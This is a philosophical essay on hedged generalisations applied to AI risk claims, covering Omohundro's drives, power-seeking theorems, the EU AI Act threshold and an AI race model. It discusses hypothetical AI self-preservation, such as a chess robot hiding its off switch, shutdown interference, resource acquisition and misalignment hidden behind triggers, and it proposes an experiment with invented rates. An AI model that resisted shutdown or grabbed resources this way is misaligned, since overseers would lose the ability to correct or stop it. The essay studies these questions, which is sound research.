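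Other philosophers and cognitive scientists have rejected the inference to "most". Strevens gives the example that sperm fertilize eggs, which is true although hardly any sperm ever do. "Normally" can refer to what something does when it works as it should, even if that rarely happens. An author who means "most" would therefore be clearer using that word.

For many risk claims, however, "most" is too strong. A model that disobeyed in 2% of long tasks could be dangerous even though it normally obeyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a combined form that avoids this problem by claiming that an increase in X normally leads to an increase in Y when the other factors stay the same. For example, an author could claim that in most models, longer tasks lead to more disobedience. Researchers could then count the models in which the rate rises, even if only from 1% to 2%. They would still have to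 decide which models to count, since the result may differ between models on sale in Europe and all models ever trained.

### Tying the hedge to a mechanism

The philosopher Michael Strevens offers the most promising way to give an open-ended hedge some content in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* (2012). He argues that scientists who make a causal generalization usually have a particular mechanism in mind, even if they don't know how it works. The hedge limits the claim to cases where the mechanism has the conditions it needs to operate and nothing interferes with it or reverses its effect. Whether a case meets these conditions depends on the mechanism itself, not on what scientists currently believe about it.

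Suppose biologists who think that ravens are black discover a population of grey but seemingly healthy ravens, and give up the generalization. Decades later, they find that an industrial pollutant had blocked a metabolic pathway that ravens need to develop black feathers. Strevens expects them to conclude that the grey ravens were never a counterexample, because the claim was about ravens' natural colouring mechanism, which the pollutant had stopped from working. In a real case, Henrietta Leavitt discovered that among certain stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud that vary in brightness, the brighter ones have longer cycles. She didn't know why they varied, but she could still make a claim about whatever mechanism was responsible, and predict that similar stars elsewhere would follow the same rule.

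On this account, a hedged claim can be false. Biologists might have discovered that the natural mechanism makes ravens grey and that the black ones were ill. Strevens also considers the economist A. W. Phillips's hypothesis that unemployment falls when inflation rises. In the 1970s, both rose. Strevens doesn't allow the hypothesis to be saved by saying that changing expectations of inflation interfered, even though there is a mechanism that works as Phillips described if those expectations stay constant. The hypothesis was about the mechanisms that actually drove Western economies after the war, and in those economies expectations could easily change.

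This gives an AI researcher something definite to investigate. Suppose she has seen several models disobey on long tasks, and claims that whatever caused this will make other models disobey too unless something interferes. If the cause is that early instructions lose influence as more text accumulates, a model that obeys because a program reminds it of those instructions is not a counterexample. But her claim would be false if the instructions lost influence in some model just as they did in the others, nothing interfered, and the model still obeyed.

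She may also find that there was no single cause. Strevens discusses two ways this can happen. Diabetes has two main types with different mechanisms, but the claim that diabetes causes high blood sugar is still useful, and researchers can refine it later. "Hysteria", by contrast, was a Victorian diagnosis for symptoms that had little in common. There is no mechanism for "hysteria causes insomnia" to describe, so on his theory the claim is neither true nor false. Disobedience on long tasks might be more like diabetes if models disobey for two or three reasons, or more like hysteria if they disobey for dozens.

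A drawback of Strevens's theory, which he openly accepts, is that people may not know what their own claims predict. Until scientists understand the mechanism, they can't always tell whether a case meets its conditions. The biologists in his example had to wait decades to learn that the grey ravens didn't count. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can't use a prediction that nobody can identify until later, even if the claim behind it is true.

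### The case against hedged laws

Earman and colleagues conclude that there are no *ceteris paribus* laws, mainly because they think such laws can't be tested. Testing a hypothesis requires deriving a prediction from it, even if only a statistical one. But "other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" and "this is an F" don't imply that this is a G, or even that it is a G with some probability, because other things may not be equal and the hedge doesn't specify how often they aren't. One could add the assumption that nothing is interfering. If that assumption can be checked, the author can write it into the law in place of the hedge. If it can't, the prediction depends on something untestable, so a failed prediction shows nothing about whether the law is true.

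Earman and colleagues also reject statistical defenses of hedged laws, arguing that if F and G go together in a large population, this supports only the precise claim that they go together in that population. Explaining the exceptions isn't enough either. Many white substances are safe to eat, and chemistry explains why each of the others isn't, but this doesn't support a law that white substances are safe to eat, other things being equal. If researchers have both a strong correlation and good explanations of the exceptions, they already have everything worth knowing, and adding "other things being equal, Fs are Gs" leads to no further prediction.

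Hedged sentences can still be useful. Earman and colleagues imagine a cancer specialist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal. Asked why, she can reply that smokers are more likely than non-smokers to have lung cancer, and that compounds in tobacco smoke make normal cells turn cancerous at a higher rate in the laboratory. Both statements are testable without a hedge. On one interpretation they suggest, her original sentence is just a short, imprecise way of conveying this information. On another, it also expresses her commitment to a research programme that tries to explain cancer largely in terms of smoking.

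The argument is very strong against an open-ended exclusive claim by itself. Strevens can reply that such a claim may still be true or false, but he agrees that scientists may not know what it predicts. That is nearly as bad for someone who needs a forecast. The argument has much less force against comparative claims, which randomised experiments can test without a list of the other factors. The specialist's first piece of information is a comparison between smokers and non-smokers.

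Someone who reads that long tasks make AI models disobedient "unless something interferes" should therefore ask the author the kind of questions the specialist could answer: which models disobeyed, how often, and what evidence there is about the cause. Without answers, the reader has nothing to test. Good answers would make the claim worth taking seriously and could replace most of the hedge.

### A hedged rule in European law

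Lawmakers also have to write general rules without foreseeing every exception. One such rule in the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, has the same threshold as the original Act.

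Under the exception on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The article doesn't list any such characteristics, so the hedge is indefinite in the philosophers' sense. But if the provider doesn't substantiate its arguments sufficiently, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the category. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the Commission's guidelines, confirms that the provider bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. The Act therefore treats doubtful cases as covered by the rule, whereas a scientist who adds "unless something interferes" stops them from counting against her claim.

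The presumption is a legal instruction about what to assume, so a weak model trained with 10²⁶ operations wouldn't make it false. But it rests on the empirical generalization that models trained with so much computation are highly capable, which can be tested because capability is defined separately from computation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Researchers could count how many of the models above the threshold meet that standard. The word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers expected most of them to.

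The count would probably fall over time, because the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, while the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed. An old model could drop out of the leading group even if nothing interfered with it. Article 51 addresses this by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

It is not entirely clear what a provider has to show. The rule links training computation to capability, and capability to systemic risk. As Article 52 is worded, a provider may concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, another law firm's commentary, describes providers as arguing instead that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Poor results on a good set of tests might be enough to support that argument, but they would show only that the model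 is an exception, not why. Without an explanation, the model is a counterexample to the link between computation and capability. It would become an explained exception only if the provider could identify a cause, such as an unusually narrow range of training material.

The presumption is especially relevant to claims about unexamined systems because of its timing. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it, and Orrick notes that this may happen before training is complete. Nobody can test the finished model at that stage, and the amount of computation is one of the few things anyone can know about it.

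### Questions to ask about an exception

Even if every exception has a good explanation, a claim still needs evidence that the factor makes a difference, as the example of the spheres showed. Comparing copper spheres with copper cubes would show that shape doesn't affect whether a body conducts. Once there is evidence that a factor does make a difference, three questions help to separate a genuine exception from an excuse.

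It matters whether the author named the interfering factor beforehand. Jones mentioned Sundays in March only after losing his race. A researcher who expects reminder programs to prevent disobedience can say so before she tests any models. A factor she discovers afterwards may be real, like the pollutant that turned the ravens grey, but her original prediction still failed in that case. If she adds the new factor to her hedge, she needs new cases to test the revised claim.

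The part of Pietroski and Rey's theory most worth keeping is the requirement for separate evidence that the interfering factor was present. A log can show that a reminder program was running, and a chemist can find a pollutant in a raven's habitat without looking at the colour of its feathers. Blaming interference only restates the failure if the sole evidence for it is that the expected outcome didn't occur.

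An author who uses a factor to explain an exception should test whether it matters in other cases. If a reminder program kept one model obedient, switching it off should make that model less obedient, and adding it to other models should make them more obedient. She must also apply the factor to cases that support her claim. If she leaves out a model that contradicts a trend because its training data was faulty, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with the Qwen models, she should check the models that fit the trend for the same fault and leave out any that have it.

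## Claims that AI systems tend towards a harmful behaviour

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill thought that a properly stated law has no exceptions. In an 1836 essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered a balloon, which seems to break the law that heavy bodies fall to the ground. Mill replied that the real law is that "all heavy bodies tend to fall". The balloon's weight pulls it down the whole time, but the air pushes it up harder. On his view, the result comes from two laws acting together, each of which may be at work in every case, rather than from one law that works in ninety-nine cases and fails in the hundredth.

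Mill applied the same idea to economics. He wrote that economists treat people as if they cared only about wealth, though no one believes this, because scientists have to study causes one at a time before they can work out the joint effect. His follower John Elliot Cairnes held that the doctrines of economics are true only as statements of what "tends to take place".

Omohundro's claim that AI systems will protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted" is most naturally read as a claim about a tendency. He is describing a pressure that he thinks will exist whether or not anyone manages to resist it, not forecasting how often AI systems will do these things.

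### Capacities that travel

Nancy Cartwright developed Mill's idea in the 1980s. She observed that physicists learn what a factor does by removing everything that might disturb it, then use their findings to explain events outside the laboratory. Those findings would be irrelevant there if they described only the undisturbed case. Cartwright concluded that scientists must be assuming that a factor has a fixed *capacity*, which it carries from one situation to another and which shows fully in the laboratory because nothing interferes with it.

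Reading a hedged law as a claim about a capacity solves a problem for other readings, which is that many such laws describe conditions that never occur and so seem to have no instances. A system can have a capacity that never produces its usual outcome, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The philosopher Andreas Hüttemann therefore takes a law to be true if systems of the relevant type have the capacity or tendency, which he calls a disposition, that the law ascribes to them. The law then needs no hedge, because a glass that is never dropped is not an exception to "glass is fragile".

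The claim "AI agents tend to resist being shut down" could be true even if no agent had ever resisted, because every developer had taken precautions. A safety researcher may want to make this claim before any agent resists, since the purpose of the warning is to prevent that. But someone who denied the claim could cite the same lack of resistance as evidence.

### The missing rule for combining tendencies

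Earman and Roberts objected that a tendency alone doesn't explain what actually happens, because it may be weaker than whatever opposes it. For example, someone who knows only that a balloon tends to fall can't tell whether it will rise.

Defenders of tendencies reply that scientists also have laws of composition, which give the joint result of several tendencies and work very well in physics. For example, if a balloon weighs 10 newtons and the air pushes it up with a force of 12 newtons, the net force is 2 newtons upward and the balloon rises. Without the weight, the net force would be 12 newtons. The balloon's tendency to fall therefore has a large, measurable effect on how it moves, even though the balloon never falls.

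For most claims about what AI systems tend to do, there is no known way to calculate how opposing tendencies combine. If a model tends to disobey on long tasks and its developer has trained it to follow instructions, no known equation gives the resulting rate of disobedience. A reader who accepts both tendencies still cannot tell whether to expect disobedience in one task out of a thousand or in every second one.

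Even in physics, the reply has a problem if every law is supposed to rest on dispositions. The law of composition would then also rest on a disposition, which might fail to manifest. That case would need a further law, and so on without end.

Peter Lipton objected that describing a tendency, or disposition, means stating the conditions under which it shows, a problem he called "Hume's revenge". For example, we might describe fragility by saying that a glass breaks if someone drops it, but it doesn't break if it lands on a cushion or is packed in foam. The speaker must either list every such condition or say that the glass breaks when dropped unless something interferes, so the old dilemma between a false claim and an empty one returns. The hedge has moved from the law into the description of the disposition. *Can Capacities rescue us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?* makes the same objection and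 adds that laws about non-fundamental things with unstable dispositions still keep their hedge. Alexander Bird, who also bases laws on dispositions, accepts a hedge for non-fundamental properties because other things can interfere with them.

Hüttemann has defended the approach against such criticism. He argues that knowing how a system behaves when undisturbed is also useful when it is disturbed, provided that a law of composition is available. That seems a good answer for balloons, since a physicist can calculate the contribution of weight without listing everything that might hold a balloon up. The answer is much weaker for AI models, which lack such a law. Their dispositions are also clearly non-fundamental and unstable, because a few hours of further training can change them.

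### The chess machine

Omohundro's argument supplies a rule of combination, though only for an idealized machine. He gave a short version at a conference in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). In it, he calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers have built the system. His example is a chess-playing robot, which he chose because it sounds harmless.

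Omohundro begins with self-improvement. If the game-playing robot finds a better way to search for moves, it will play better in every later game. But a botched change that altered its goal would do damage for the rest of its existence. A robot able to rewrite itself therefore has reason to study its own workings first and make its goal explicit. Its designers might block access to its code, but Omohundro expected a sufficiently capable system to look for a way around this, perhaps by building a second program to make the changes.

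The next step comes from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome).

According to a theorem dating back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility can be exploited into losing resources without getting anything it values in return. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, burning fuel. Competitors in markets and in nature punish only the weaknesses they have already discovered, but a machine that examines its own design could look for all of its own weaknesses. Omohundro therefore expects such a machine to become more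 and more like the rational agent of economic theory.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that a rational agent would protect its utility function. Its example is a chess-playing robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows exceptions, though he considers most of them odd or unlikely. A machine might delete part of its utility function if storing it took too many resources, or might adopt a taste for revenge and reveal it to rivals as a deterrent. A machine whose utility depended on the contents of its own utility function might also change them.

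A robot whose utility function counts only chess victories would soon have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Its utility function gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get these resources.

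Suppose, for example, that the robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It would win 1,000 more if left running, but there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off before it plays any of them. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. Hiding the switch would cut the chance to 10% but take up the time it needs to win 50 games, so the robot hides the switch because doing so has a higher expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000 − 50 = 850.

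Suppose the designers counteract this by subtracting 400 from the utility of hiding the switch. Hiding it is then worth only 450, so the robot leaves it alone. But if 2,000 victories are at stake, doing nothing is worth 1,000 and hiding the switch is worth 0.9 × 2,000 − 50 − 400 = 1,350, so the same penalty is no longer enough. Inside this model, tendencies add together, much as forces do, and we can calculate exactly how much counteraction is needed. For a real AI system, nobody knows the corresponding numbers, or whether any such numbers describe it well.

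In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the claim that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once it is switched off. This is hard to dispute, but it only describes what the machine *should* do given its goal. Predicting what machines *will* do also requires assuming that they have such goals, can foresee being switched off, and act on what they foresee.

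*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a Utrecht University blog post (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), criticises this step. It reads Omohundro's paper as being about existing kinds of AI and calls the worry misguided. The objection does hold for an ordinary chess program, which compares only board positions and so doesn't consider whether it will be switched off. Omohundro did tell his audience that his conclusion covered all the systems discussed at the conference, but only once they became powerful enough and had gone through learning and self-improvement.

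Whether the claim has content therefore depends on what "sufficiently advanced" means, which is where Lipton's objection applies. If it means "advanced enough to show the drives", the claim is empty. The claim has content if the phrase refers to something researchers can check separately, such as whether a system can predict the effects of being switched off and use that prediction to choose among actions.

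### "Could" and "very likely would"

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known claims about AI, including Omohundro's, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Their assessment of his argument, also posted online as *AI prediction case study 5*, is one of the most useful because it separates the weak claim that an AI of generic design *could* end up with the drives from the strong claim that it *very likely would*, which his wording does not distinguish.

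They consider the weak claim almost certainly true. Each step in the argument makes the machine better at achieving its original goal, so nothing in its programming prevents that step. Only unusual or specially tailored goals would safely rule out the drives.

The strong claim needs further assumptions, which Armstrong and colleagues look for by treating humans as possible counterexamples. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, the argument ought to apply to humans too. But people don't maximize expected utility. Financial traders may come closest, and only at work. Many people turn down high-powered careers, and some avoid becoming more rational on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. Omohundro had cited the human wish for self-improvement as support for his argument, so Armstrong and colleagues treat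 its absence in some people as evidence against it. The strong claim must therefore assume either that typical advanced AIs would have different motivations from a large part of humanity, or that typical humans would also develop the drives if someone made them superintelligent.

A commenter on the post thought some of these examples missed the point, because someone who gives up mental sharpness for pleasure is trading a means for an end. They may still value rationality as a means, just as someone who spends money on a holiday in Tahiti may still have earned it in order to buy things. That seems right about pleasure, but it doesn't explain people who refuse to improve their reasoning and get nothing else they want in exchange.

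Armstrong and colleagues also question the step from the theorem to the claim that a machine would remake itself as a maximizer. Calculating expected utility in full takes more computation than any real agent has, so the machine could gain only part of the benefit. A maximizer also sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes, so a machine that didn't fully understand its own values might permanently lose some of them by writing down the wrong function. And an agent that someone could exploit in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely fall for the same blatant trick repeatedly. A group of agents might even agree to forgo this kind of rationality to stay on good terms. So the strong claim also assumes that the benefit of becoming harder to exploit outweighs these drawbacks, which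 is most plausible where competition is fierce.

Calling an AI a "maximizer" gives little basis for predicting its behaviour, because any sequence of decisions maximizes *some* utility function if the function can be as complicated as one likes. To predict from a utility function alone that a system will steal computing power, one has to assume that realistic AIs resemble one another enough for general claims about them to hold, perhaps because their goals are much simpler than human morality. One also has to assume that the drives would be very strong, since an AI might be drawn towards extra resources and still not harm anybody to get them. Armstrong and colleagues find these assumptions plausible but unproven.

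They also mention, as support, that critics kept proposing easy solutions to the danger and the argument's defenders kept finding flaws in them. This is a reason to doubt the next easy solution, but it is weak evidence for the strong claim, since a danger can be difficult to rule out and still be unlikely.

Finally, they suggest reading the whole argument as a simplified model of an agent, like the supply and demand curves that economists draw for simplified buyers and sellers. The model could then be useful even if no real AI matched it. A designer who thought her system was safer than the chess robot would have to say how it differs from the model, for example that it has no goal extending beyond the present conversation, and others could check whether this was true. Researchers have since proved theorems about power-seeking in such models. On this reading, the claim is no longer about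 how likely the drives are, but designers can use it to decide which features to examine.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea more cautiously. He argued that some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and noted that most people file their tax returns but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

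Bostrom also explicitly hedges his claim that an agent is more likely to recognize such useful goals the more intelligent it is, *ceteris paribus*. The claim gives only the direction of the relationship. His exceptions are more extensive than Omohundro's. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having incoherent beliefs, and one that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily may not find more of them worth the effort. Software that can copy itself may care little about any particular machine, so an AI that let someone switch off one of its copies would not be evidence against the thesis. Bostrom says he can predict the pursuit of these goals but not the particular actions. A tester who watches only for attempts to disable an off switch could therefore miss the behaviour.

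### Taking the restraint away

Even when a harmful behaviour hasn't appeared, the claim that AI systems tend towards it has two implications that its denial lacks. The behaviour should appear if someone removes whatever was counteracting it. Preventing it should also take effort, and more effort where the pressure towards it is stronger, as with the chess robot that had 2,000 victories at stake. Bostrom illustrates the first implication with a hypothetical AI whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation is the best way to get more decimals, and turn on them as soon as it isn't.

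An experiment to test whether AI systems tend towards a harmful behaviour has to vary the restraint on that behaviour separately from the supposed source of pressure towards it. Suppose a researcher gives an AI agent 400 tasks and announces during each one that she is about to shut the agent down. The supposed source of pressure is unfinished work, so the agent still has work to do in half of the tasks and none in the other half. The restraint is the usual instruction to accept a shutdown, which she leaves out of randomly chosen tasks in each half.

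| Invented rate of interference with the shutdown | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Work unfinished | 1% | 20% |
| Work finished | 1% | 1% |

These figures would fit Omohundro's reasoning well, because removing the instruction matters only when a shutdown would prevent the agent from completing its task. If the rate had also risen to 20% for finished work, the instruction would have been suppressing some tendency, but probably not one that came from pursuing the task. If the rate had stayed at 1% for both finished and unfinished work, the result would count against the claim for this agent, unless there was independent evidence that something else was restraining it.

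Even the favourable result would leave room for doubt, because the agent might interfere to follow its order to finish the task rather than from a general tendency to protect itself. Without the instruction, it has no clear guidance about what to do when a shutdown conflicts with that order. The researcher could check by telling the agent that another agent will complete the task. If it still interferes as often, the order to finish is a less likely explanation.

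Developers often train a model to counteract a harmful behaviour. Training is much harder to remove than an instruction, and its effect is harder to determine. It may have removed the tendency, in which case the claim is now false of that model. Or it may have left the tendency in place and blocked its expression, as foam protects a glass without making it less fragile. Good behaviour in the usual tests doesn't show which of these happened.

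The subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes one way the tendency might survive: "common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers". Emergent misalignment is misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training to situations the training didn't cover, and a contextual trigger is a feature of the situation that brings out the misbehaviour. A developer who tested such a model only on ordinary requests would conclude that the intervention had worked.

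A researcher looking for a suppressed tendency should therefore vary the setting too, for example by including requests that resemble the original training. As with interfering factors, she has to name the settings in advance, or she could blame every failure to find the tendency on a trigger she hasn't found yet.

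## Claims derived from mathematical models

Some claims about AI risk factors are proved in a mathematical model of a simplified world rather than drawn from observed cases. If the mathematics is right, the result is certain to hold wherever the model's assumptions do. Applying it to a real AI system requires separate evidence that the system meets those assumptions, or comes close enough that the differences don't matter.

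In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's informal argument into a theorem of this kind. Their universe consists of separate regions, and an agent chooses what to do in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for how each region ends up. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where people live. If it can extract more resources there than it spends, and the surplus would let it do better in other regions than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

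An agent that cares a little about the region may still take resources from it. If the agent can achieve 100 units of utility elsewhere without the extra resources and 130 with them, the theorem guarantees that it will take resources from the region as long as the region's condition can change the agent's utility by less than 30 units.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. They also admit that their agent is more or less omniscient, since it always finds the best strategy, and that practical algorithms must rely on approximations. But as with the chess robot, a critic can use the theorem to say exactly where a real system would differ. For example, a powerful AI might care enough about people to leave them alone, or it might lose more than it gained by taking their resources.

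### Counting reward functions

That theorem takes the agent's goal as given. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what agents would do under most of the goals they could have. They used finite Markov decision processes, a standard way to model an agent that acts one step at a time. Each process has a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward, with later rewards weighted by a discount rate, γ. When γ is close to 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

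In the simplest interesting case, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other lets the agent choose between two states, A and B, where it then stays. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, only the reward in the final state matters, so the agent picks the door that leads to the state with the highest reward. Suppose the rewards for the three states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state then has a one-in-three chance of being the best, so the agent picks the second door two times in three. With 99 final states behind that door instead of two, the agent would pick it 99 times in 100.

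The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. There are six ways to assign any three different rewards, say 5, 2 and 0, to "off", A and B. "Off" gets the 5 in two of these, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements the *orbit* of a reward function. They say one action is optimal more often than another "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. They proved that, under some conditions, this holds whenever the options available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, with the states relabelled. The guarantee covers only half of each orbit, less than the two-thirds in the example.

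An agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run will tend to avoid being switched off, because "off" leads to no other state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but allowing any scoring system. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so the agent does better by surviving under most reward functions.

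The *power* of a state is, roughly, the average over reward functions of the best an agent can achieve from there. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Being free to choose between outcomes A and B has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Optimal agents do not always seek power. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, one action gives an agent a power of 3/4 and another gives it 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The first action provides an extra option that is valuable on average, but the second reaches most goals more directly.

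### From possible goals to trained systems

The figure of two-thirds is a forecast about a real system only if all six arrangements of the rewards are equally likely. Suppose developers train an agent to accept being switched off, and this makes each of the two arrangements that favour "off" ten times as likely as each of the other four. The probability that the agent stays on is then 4 ÷ (4 + 20), or about 17%, even though the theorem still holds.

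Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely in practice than others. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents usually can't observe the whole state of the world, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They further suggest that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but explicitly label this a conjecture.

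The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a capable system trained on reasonably good data needn't be lucky to have acceptable goals. He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a man who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

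Thorstad's other main objection concerns how the modeller divides the world into states. He replaces "off" with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but never leave. If the small example had ten such states alongside A and B, the best of the twelve would be in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would then choose to go there. Either the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it also undermines the original argument, because the number of states would then be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

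This seems to me the more damaging objection, since it applies even before anyone trains anything.

 The number of outcomes behind a door matters only if the agent cares about the differences between them.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality from Turner's earlier work. Their results cover any decision-making procedure that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, including many imperfect ones. But the results still concern most settings of the parameter, which may not include the settings developers choose. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that the theory applies to learned policies "insofar as" they optimize the reward function they were trained on.

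The same gap, between picking agents from a whole range of possible ones and predicting what one trained agent will do, came up in an online exchange involving Elstner, along with work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that tries to close it. They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, assumed that the agent learns one of these, and proved that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is an improvement because it rules out goals that training would have corrected. But it still assumes that training doesn't favour goals that generalize well over goals that generalize badly, an assumption Thorstad would deny.

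Thorstad also thinks the theorems support a much weaker conclusion than people want to draw from them. An agent with power, in Turner's sense, is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, including saving the whales. As with Omohundro's drives, the argument for catastrophe also requires that the agent want power badly enough to disempower humanity to get it. However, Thorstad's own evidence that language models have better values is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds, but a model's answers in conversation may differ from what it does when carrying out a task.

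In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that an AI's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks which choices would be rational for her if she could have any possible desires. He distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, for example, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take time and he would probably fail.

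Gallow found that an agent with random desires, whom he calls Sia, tends to leave less to chance, preserve her desires and choose actions that give her more choices later. She leaves less to chance because a gamble mixes good outcomes with bad ones, so it is less often the best choice available. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper, argues that rationality doesn't require her to preserve her desires. Gallow found no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

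The small example is consistent with both this result and Turner's, though the two may seem to contradict each other. "Off" is as likely to be better than A as worse, and likewise for B. The agent stays on two times in three only because staying on leads to two states instead of one, which is Gallow's tendency towards more choices. The tendencies can also conflict. Gallow told readers of a draft that an action that leads to more choices usually leaves more to chance, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the case they had raised. He asked those who disliked his way of spreading probability over desires to propose another. That is fair, because nobody can say what "most goals" would lead an agent to do without some way of weighting them.

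The theorems are therefore most useful to developers as a warning about an agent's default behaviour. If nothing in training favours accepting a shutdown, and staying on leads to more outcomes that the agent distinguishes between, developers should not expect it to accept one by chance. Experiments are needed to find out how far training has changed the odds.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a different risk factor, competition. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety.

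Each team has a capability, *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when a rival's safe victory is as good as the team's own, to 1, when it is as bad as a disaster. The model's predictions are Nash equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

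Suppose that two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, that both know this, and that enmity is at its maximum. The leader can set its safety level as high as 0.2, the gap in capability, without being overtaken, even if the other team takes no precautions. At that level, the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the other team could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.1, and would prefer that to losing.

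Reducing enmity to 0.5 lets the leader raise its safety to 0.4. To win, its rival would have to drop its safety just below 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2, and it can get the same payoff by losing (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). In general, the leader can raise its safety to the gap divided by *e*, up to a limit of 1, without tempting its rival to undercut it. A third team with a capability of 0.6 would halve the gap and so lower the leader's safety.

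If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each must weigh a safer victory against a lower chance of winning. With *n* teams, the two balance at *s* = μ ÷ (*n* × *e*), again capped at 1. At maximum enmity, these rules give the following risks.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% |
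| Two teams, μ = 0.5 | 75% | 83% |

The figures match Armstrong and colleagues' main results. More teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks, as in the bottom row. The researchers were surprised that information increases it too. Teams that know they are nearly level drop almost all their precautions, and on average this outweighs the greater care of teams that know they are far ahead.

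### Changing the rules of the race

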